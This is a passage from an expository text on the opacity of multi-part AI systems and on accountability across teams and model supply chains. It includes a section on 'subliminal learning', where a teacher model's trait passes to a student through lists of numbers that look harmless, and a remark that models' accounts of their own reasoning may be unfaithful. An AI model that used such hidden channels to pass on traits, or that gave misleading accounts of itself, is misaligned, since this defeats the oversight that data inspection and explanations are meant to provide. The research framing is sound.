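Burrell's remark that large software can be opaque even to its programmers also applies to systems with no trained models in them. The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that mistakes in global climate models are hard to locate, even though the models are divided into modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and so on. Research centres reuse code for decades and patch it so that the modules work together. A patch in the ocean module may compensate for an error in the atmosphere module, and later code may come to depend on both.

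If a climate model gets rainfall wrong, scientists can't simply test each module to find the one that caused the error. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that tracing results to particular parts of a complex climate model is extremely difficult or even impossible. The problem recurred when several recent models gave implausible values for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a conference abstract, calls explaining these values "no easy task".

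Diagnosing errors in a system of several parts seems possible in at least some cases. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that scientists can diagnose some errors in climate models, perhaps because they have a working knowledge of the models that they can't fully put into words. O'Loughlin suggests that they write down in advance which errors they expect and build a shared collection of known ones. Climate scientists also know much of the physics that their code is supposed to follow, whereas teams that build loan systems have no comparable theory of who repays.

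### Repairing one part of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured what happens to a whole system when somebody repairs one part. Their example, which was in real use, writes captions for photographs in three stages:

1. A visual detector lists words for the things and activities in the picture, each with a score.
2. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the picture.
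3. A reranker chooses the caption that best matches the picture.

Building a better detector just to see whether it would help is expensive, so the researchers paid people online to correct a component's output for 1,000 images. They then passed the corrected version to the next stage and had people rate the final captions.

| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
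| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities didn't help and may have done slight harm, though differences of about one point could be chance. Fixing a mistake could also make an individual caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". After people removed that word, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

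Another caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence. The mistake is hard to blame on one component, since improving any of the three might have prevented it.

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help most, but a better reranker helped more. On average, the parts interacted less than these examples suggest. Repairing the components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while repairing them together gained 29.1. A manager could have used the separate figures to decide where to spend money, but nobody could have used them to predict the caption for the teddy bear.

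### Which agent caused the failure, and when

Many newer systems are teams of *agents*, language models that can act by browsing the web or running code. Each agent has a role and sends the others messages in ordinary English. Anyone can read the messages, so it should be fairly easy to see where a team went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they count the earliest one if a run contains several. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

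Next, the researchers gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. Averaged the same way, random guessing would find the right step 11.6% of the time. Agents are easier to identify than steps because there are fewer of them, and because a guess at the wrong step may still name the right agent. On the longer logs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports 59.8% for agents and 6.9% for steps with GPT-4o, and adds that a model used as a judge often picks the right agent for the wrong reason.

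Newer models are much better at this. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, first on plain logs and then with a graph built by another agent. The graph shows how each piece of work influenced later ones. None of the methods below had the correct answer to the team's task. The short logs have up to 10 steps, and the long ones up to 130.

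| Method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log (2026) | 46.4% | 22.4% | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with graph (2026) | 55.2% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 63.8% |

A few other results for long logs are higher, but even the best methods miss the marked step in most of these logs. *ReCast* (2026), a method trained for the task, finds it in 33.3% of long logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but its percentages imply a sample of only 28 long logs.

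Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small open models. With the best prompt, one model identified the right step in 14.3% of short logs, while a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%. They conclude that the models contain the answer but don't output it. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model wasn't, so the probe may partly have learned where in a log the labels tend to fall.

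Labels can be very easy to guess without reading the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. On three sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time. Who&When is less vulnerable to such guessing, since always naming the first step is right for only 16% of its short logs. The newer models must therefore be using some of the content.

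The last-step rule did well because most of these failures had no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, looking for an action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and the convention is to label the point where it stopped. The share of failures with a decisive step ranged from 0% to 87.4%, depending on the agent and the task.

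Even when a mistake is clear, which step is to blame depends on how blame is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5. Who&When would blame step 3, because it is the earliest step whose correction would save the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame step 5, because the team could still recover until the checker failed. An engineer who wants a reliable team would probably look at both steps.

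### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified what went wrong in 1,642 runs of seven popular multi-agent systems. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but these rates are probably out of date because the systems used models from 2025 or earlier. The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: poor design of the system, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Repeating steps (15.7%) and failing to recognise that the task was finished (12.4%) were among the most common failures.

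In one run, an agent in charge of a phone had the required username format but didn't pass it on. The supervising agent didn't request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username. Testing either agent alone might not have revealed the problem, since one had the information and the other only needed to receive it.

A classification like this describes failures but doesn't establish their causes. Changing the system is a better way to test for causes. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, an agent sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same underlying model, so the way the agents were organised caused at least part of the problem.

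Rare failures may take a lot of data to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs included every broad category, but only about 81% of the detailed labels. A company that investigates its first few dozen failures will probably learn the general pattern but miss some of the unusual failures.

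### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

With captions and messages, an investigator can at least read what one part passes to the next. A result from 2025, known as *subliminal learning*, shows that this isn't always enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, and repeat it with open models:

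1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love wolves, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Students trained this way often named the teacher's favourite. A person who inspected the training data would have found only numbers.

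A toy model with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a single weight *w* affects both what a model writes in number lists and what it answers about animals:

Chance that the next digit is 7 = 0.10 + 0.1*w*

Chance of answering "wolf" = 0.10 + 0.5*w*

The teacher has *w* = 0.4, so it writes 7 in 14% of places and answers "wolf" 30% of the time. The student starts at *w* = 0. Training it to match the teacher's digits moves *w* to 0.4, which also changes how often it answers "wolf". If the student had another weight that affected only digits, training could change that weight instead, without affecting the student's answers about animals.

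Something like this may explain when the effect appears. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a limited addition to them. The *rank* of the addition sets how flexible it is. In one open model, the chance that an answer mentioned wolves was 8.9% before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% after training at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

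The effect also depended on the prompt. The 50.4% figure came from training and testing with the same opening instruction, which introduced the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues left that instruction out of the test, the figure was 12.9%. When they used an instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, it was 97.9%. They therefore consider the effect fragile. But they couldn't study the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

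The trait is harder to catch because it depends on the prompt. A company that tested the student without the opening instruction might find nothing, then add the instruction in its product and see the model behave differently. Someone investigating the student's odd answers would also need to know which model had produced its training data, since they couldn't work that out from the data alone.

### When separate parts make a system easier to understand

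Someone with the right records can easily explain the loan system at the start of this section. If the lender logs both scores, the formula and the version of the risk model, an investigator can put the old risk score back and see the total rise from 0.46 to 0.58. If a single large network had made the decision from raw bank records, the investigator would have no risk score to put back.

Better records also make it easier to trace failures in teams of agents. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete logs of everything each agent received and wrote. Giving an automated investigator the inputs and the description of the system increased how often it found the right step from 17% to 30% of cases, and the right agent from 54% to 66%. When it could also rerun the system from a chosen step, it found the right step in 33% of cases.

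The same information can also be easier or harder to use depending on how it is arranged. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding or removing anything. The share of short logs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 named the right step rose from 19.8% to 45.2%, but for Claude Opus 5 it rose only 2.4 points. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removed irrelevant details from the logs, which improved all six methods tested.

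These advantages require that people can read what passes between the parts, and that nothing important passes any other way. Nushi and colleagues could repair the captioning system by hand because its parts exchanged words and sentences. If the detector had passed on a list of activations instead, people online could not have corrected them. In the subliminal learning experiment, people could read the numbers but could not tell from them what effect they would have.

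Each part must also stay the same until somebody deliberately changes it. Sculley and colleagues recommend that teams use a frozen copy of another team's output until they have checked the new version, and restrict access so that they know every user. The lender's program could have kept using the old risk scores while somebody worked out a new cutoff. But frozen copies go out of date, and teams have to maintain several versions.

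It is harder to define what a learned part should do than what an ordinary program should do. An engineer can test a sorting program against an exact specification, but Sculley and colleagues point out that people use machine learning when they can't specify the desired behaviour without data. The risk team can check that half of the people who score 0.5 repay. That test can pass while the lending decisions get worse, so someone also has to test the complete system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes this point about automated systems generally, where accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

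Rerunning a system gives weaker evidence about what caused a failure when its parts behave randomly, as language models usually do. Suppose a team of models failed a task but would succeed in 40% of reruns from a given step without any correction. An investigator who corrects that step, reruns it three times and counts any success as proof has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of confirming a correction that does nothing. Comparing many reruns with and without the correction avoids this mistake, but it can be slow if each run takes hours.

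Clean divisions between parts help an investigator find which part made the difference, but they don't explain what happened inside that part. For example, a lender's log can show that an application was refused because of a risk score of 0.5, but if the risk model is a large neural network, the applicant may still be unable to learn why her score is 0.5.

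## What many teams and reused models do to understanding

Suppose the applicant with a risk score of 0.5 keeps asking the reason for the score, and the lender tries to find out. The lender's risk team adapted a *pre-trained model*, which another company had trained and published for general use. A contractor labelled some of the data, and the engineer who chose which past loans to include has left. Each of them knew part of the answer, and the lender may no longer be able to reach them all.

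In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of *many hands*. When many people have contributed to a harm, it is often unclear whom to blame, because the people who made the decisions may be far from the most visible cause. She found this problem at four levels in ordinary software: no single person in a company makes every decision about a program, separate groups of engineers write separate parts of it, programs depend on other programs that may be unreliable, and the hardware may also be at fault.

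Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) restated the problem for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Some people define the task and collect the data, others choose the kind of model, others train many versions and keep the one that scores best, and others monitor it in use. A bias in the data can grow along the way. A company that adapts a pre-trained model also takes on the results of someone else's version of this process. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think people can trace harms back through these steps, and that the difficulty is technical.

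### Knowing how a system works and answering for it

When many people contribute to a system, it may be that nobody knows how the whole system works, or that nobody has to answer for what it does. Either problem can occur without the other. A lender could appoint a director who must justify every refusal to the regulator but has no idea how the risk model works. Or three engineers at three companies could know between them exactly why a score fell, while each company's contract makes the other two companies responsible.

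Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability. In it, somebody must explain and justify their conduct to a *forum*, such as a court or regulator, which can question them, judge the answers and perhaps impose a penalty. On this account, losing the explanation weakens accountability without removing it. The lender's director could still pay a fine, but couldn't tell the regulator what went wrong. Weak accountability can also make a system harder to understand, because a company that never has to answer for the system has less reason to pay for records of how it works.

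When everyone expects a system to make some errors, people can more easily avoid answering for them. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. It will be wrong for about 60 of every 1,000 patients. Suppose 45 of these cases are truly ambiguous and the other 15 result from a batch of images that a contractor labelled carelessly. The developers can truthfully say that the system is performing as expected, and nobody has a reason to look for the bad batch.

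Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy about who should be accountable when AI systems fail. They report that spreading decisions about a system over many people leaves users who lack deep knowledge of it unable to challenge it. They conclude that designers should build systems that people can question, contest and adjust in use. That seems sensible, but they interviewed experts, so their evidence about what users can do is indirect.

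### What gets lost between teams

Knowledge can be lost within a single organisation. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, most of them outside the big technology companies, about how machine learning specialists and software engineers work together on products that contain a trained model. About half of the participants worked mainly on machine learning and nine mainly on software engineering. The study found problems at three points in this collaboration.

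Problems often began when the people building a model received some data and a request for high accuracy, but little information about what the product was for. This happened both in the thirteen organisations that built the model first and designed a product around it later, and in another thirteen that added a model to an existing product. Only two participants from these teams had received any requirement about fairness. A data scientist at the lender might therefore never learn that the score would decide who gets a loan rather than who gets an advertisement.

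Training data caused the most disagreement. The team that builds a model usually isn't the one that collects and understands the data, and written descriptions were almost never good enough. Staff kept the missing details in their heads. One participant's records had up to 10,000 features each because other teams "just dump features there", and the participant had given up keeping track of them. Another wanted to spend a week or two with someone who knew the data, because a modeller who misreads it may build on the mistake. Some data sources also changed without warning.

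More knowledge disappeared when engineers put the model into the product. Data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers took it to mean speed. At one company, the two sides had made different assumptions about the model's inputs and didn't discover this until late in the project. At another, participants said that, because of poor documentation, they had lost knowledge and even the model itself when staff left.

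Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how a product behaved once it was running. Model teams often thought their responsibility ended when they delivered an accurate model, and in several organisations the product team hadn't planned to test the whole system either. In organisations like these, the lender's earlier mistake with the recalibrated risk scores could last for months.

Interviews like these are good for finding out how knowledge gets lost, but not how often. In several organisations the researchers spoke to only one person. They interviewed few managers and no clients, and developers on government projects were more likely to decline an interview. Ten participants commented on a draft and broadly agreed with it, which makes the descriptions more likely to be accurate but is not evidence that the 28 organisations are typical. The researchers also did not test the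 participants' understanding, for example by asking them to predict what their own system would do, as in the experiments described earlier.

### Work that stops at the edge of a module

Some of this ignorance is deliberate. Engineers divide large programs into modules so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the others, and large software would hardly be possible otherwise. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) uses interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects to study how this habit affects people's sense of responsibility.

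Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought somebody earlier or later in the chain should deal with it. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared the job to making equipment that makes pipe, and didn't see how to stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts said the client who deployed the service was responsible for any bias. Another participant, who worked much closer to the users at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers.

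Each of these attitudes is understandable, but together they can leave a problem unchecked. The maker of the lender's pre-trained model might expect the risk team to test it for bias, since only the risk team knows how the model will be used. The risk team might leave the testing to the staff who make the lending decisions. Those staff can't see the training data, so they might assume that the maker had tested the model.

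One participant learned more about a project's purpose because she looked at the training data. The client wanted software for what it called "object tracking", but the videos showed garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She realised that the system would report them whenever they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client left. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person to inspect the videos. If so, nobody would have had doubts about the project if the work had been divided slightly differently.

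This suggests that the engineers could have understood more about the consequences of their work than their jobs required. Widder and Nafus therefore criticise ethics checklists that assume one engineer can see and control the whole system. One participant, who talked to customers, thought he might be better placed to fill in such a checklist than the engineers who usually did. Widder and Nafus would prefer people to build relationships with those just before and after them in the chain.

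The researchers found some participants through personal contacts and referrals, and all but one of the 27 were men. The engineers described their responsibilities in the interviews, but they may act differently when a problem arises. The interviews also can't show what share of harms goes unaddressed for this reason.

### How far a company can see

When a system involves several companies, much of the relevant information is unavailable even to people who want it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and may know their suppliers and customers too, but often knows nothing beyond that.

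One of their examples is exam-supervision software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and is sold to universities. If the recognition works badly for some groups of students, so will the exam software. The university may notice strange results but be unable to tell which company's product caused them. Amazon knows how it trained the system but may know little about the lighting and cameras in students' bedrooms.

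This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessments. To assess a risk properly, somebody has to know both how a company produced the system and how people are using it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no single company knows enough about both. Customers could ask for more information, but most depend on a large provider far more than it depends on them, and smaller ones have to accept its standard contract.

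The information may still exist, divided among several companies. Suppose seven companies form a line, from the lender to a firm that labels data, and each can identify the two nearest companies on each side. None can identify more than four of the other six, but a regulator could reconstruct the whole chain by questioning three of them. The lender would name the second and third companies, the third would name the fourth and fifth, and the fifth would name the last two.

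This works only if the companies have to answer and the chain stays the same. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the chain may change from one use to the next. For example, software that detects a face in a video might send the picture to another company's service to identify the person, and that service might alert a third company. If no face appears, the other two companies play no part. A list of contracts wouldn't show who had contributed to a particular result, so an investigator would need a log of where the data went.

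Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. They note that the EU's highest court has confirmed people's right to learn who received their personal data. But a company that doesn't know who the recipients are may give only general categories, so the horizon limits this remedy too. They base their argument on law and on how cloud services operate. They didn't survey companies, so how far a typical company can see has yet to be measured.

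### Family trees of models

Public records provide evidence on a far larger scale than interviews. Hugging Face is a website where people publish models for others to download and adapt. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models there for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and linked each adapted model to the "parent" listed in its record.

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 "children", five were *fine-tuned*, or trained further on new data. The other 13 were *quantised*, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely so that the model would run on a smaller machine. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

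The main documentation for a model is its *model card*, a page that may describe its purpose, training data, test results and limitations. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of the models, though half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. When both a parent model and the model adapted from it had a card, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of the adapted models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

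A shorter card can avoid losing information by referring readers to the parent's card, but only if it names the parent correctly. The family trees come from these records, so a copy whose maker didn't name the parent looks like an unrelated model. Guessing the parent from similar descriptions would be unreliable, because Laufer and colleagues found that two models with the same parent usually had records more similar to each other's than to the parent's.

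These gaps matter because someone investigating a model's behaviour may need to know which other models it came from or learned from, as in the subliminal learning experiments.

### What the records leave out

Several groups have measured how much information the records contain. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 models on Hugging Face. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced datasets into models and models into applications, focusing on three common licences that let anyone reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice.

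| Record | Share that had it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a card | 67% | Laufer and colleagues |
| Model's licence stated | 32% | *When Models Meet Users* |
| Information on bias | 18% | *When Models Meet Users* |
| Training dataset disclosed | 14% | *When Models Meet Users* |
| Full licence text supplied with the model | 4.2% | Jewitt and colleagues |
| Dataset's copyright notice kept by a model trained on it | 27.6% | Jewitt and colleagues |
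| Model's copyright notice kept by an application | 5.8% | Jewitt and colleagues |

The samples differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The last two percentages also rest on few cases, because they cover only those where the original dataset or model had proper documents to pass on. That was true of 2.3% of 1,015 datasets (about 23) and 3.2% of 4,077 models (about 130). By contrast, 74.2% of the software applications included both the licence text and a copyright notice of their own. Developers evidently can keep such records, but they rarely do so for models.

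A licence tells the next user what a model's maker allows and, through the copyright notice, who the maker is. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes a model on to include a copy of the terms. Adapted versions released under a different licence most often had one without any such conditions. If the licence changed in 15% of models at every step, about 52% of models four steps from the original would have kept its licence throughout.

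The same thing happens when people build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of these cases, developers removed restrictions by adopting a more permissive licence. A developer who reads only the latest licence could break the original terms without knowing they existed.

Missing records aren't confined to the many Hugging Face models that hardly anyone uses. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted downloads instead of models, and trained staff checked the details of the 2,875 most popular models. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available. By 2025 the figure was 39%. Part of the fall may reflect a change in what people download, since small models for classifying text have given way to large ones that generate text and images.

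Longpre and colleagues also found that users increasingly get models from intermediaries. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Repackaging is useful, but it puts another step between the user and the people who trained the model.

Public records may leave out things that people know. A company could keep excellent private notes on a model whose public card is blank, and a research paper may name a dataset that the card omits. The records also can't show whether anyone reads them. Even a complete record wouldn't explain what a model's neurons compute, though it would show an investigator which data to search and whom to ask.

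### Code written by a language model

Engineers can be responsible for code they never understood. A participant in Nahar and colleagues' study complained of software engineers who worked on machine learning without knowing its basic ideas: "They just copy-paste code." An engineer who accepts a program written by a language model is in a similar position, except that the code may be new and have no earlier author to consult.

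The amount of code matters too. Suppose a model produces 5,000 lines in a day, and an engineer can carefully read 200 lines an hour. Reading one day's output would take 25 hours. A company using the model must slow it down, pay several people to read, or accept code that nobody has read properly. Tests can catch many mistakes in unread code, but only in the behavior that somebody thought to test.

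The engineer can ask the model why it wrote a line, but its answer may not give the real reason, as the tests of written reasoning showed. Still, programmers can read the code and run it one step at a time, which makes it much easier to investigate than a network's weights. Among the causes of opacity that Mann and colleagues described, the obstacle here is mostly a shortage of time or skill.

Measuring the loss of understanding would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could have some engineers write a program by hand and others write it with a model's help, then ask both groups to find a fault or predict the effect of a change. Asking engineers whether they understand the code would be a poor substitute, since the data scientists in the earlier experiments were confident in charts they had misread.

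### Inventories and signed records

Manufacturers list a product's parts in a bill of materials, and some software companies do the same for their programs. An *AI bill of materials* extends the practice to models. It has standard, machine-readable fields for details such as the datasets, licence and known limitations.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much of this information is available in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. From 2.9 million models, they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and used a free tool to generate an inventory for each. The required fields were always complete, but fields specific to AI, including those for limitations and environmental impact, were often empty or poorly filled in.

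The required fields do little more than identify the model and give the inventory its standard structure. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell the lender that its inventory had every required field, even if nobody knew what data the model had learned from. An empty field, however, may only mean that the tool overlooked the information in a long card or a linked paper. The researchers generated the inventories themselves, so the results also don't show whether companies use such lists when choosing a model.

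Software can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes recovering missing details from a model's configuration file, which specifies things like its size and number of layers. This may help identify a model's family, but it is less likely to reveal the training data, because two models with the same layers can learn from entirely different records. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that they say can resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in applications.

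Other remedies depend on people agreeing in advance what to tell each other. Nahar and colleagues recommend written agreements about data quality and quantity, and automatic checks that warn a team when the data changes. Teams that could hire their own data collectors and set expectations for them were noticeably more satisfied. Even then, one participant found that labelling companies given the same vague instructions produced very different labels.

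A more reliable method is to make the record during training rather than reconstruct it later. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that does this and signs the result. The record includes a *hash* of each dataset, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a file is the one the developers used, but a match doesn't show whether the data is good. If a contractor had marked half of the repaid loans as unpaid and the risk team had trained its model on those labels, the hash would still match.
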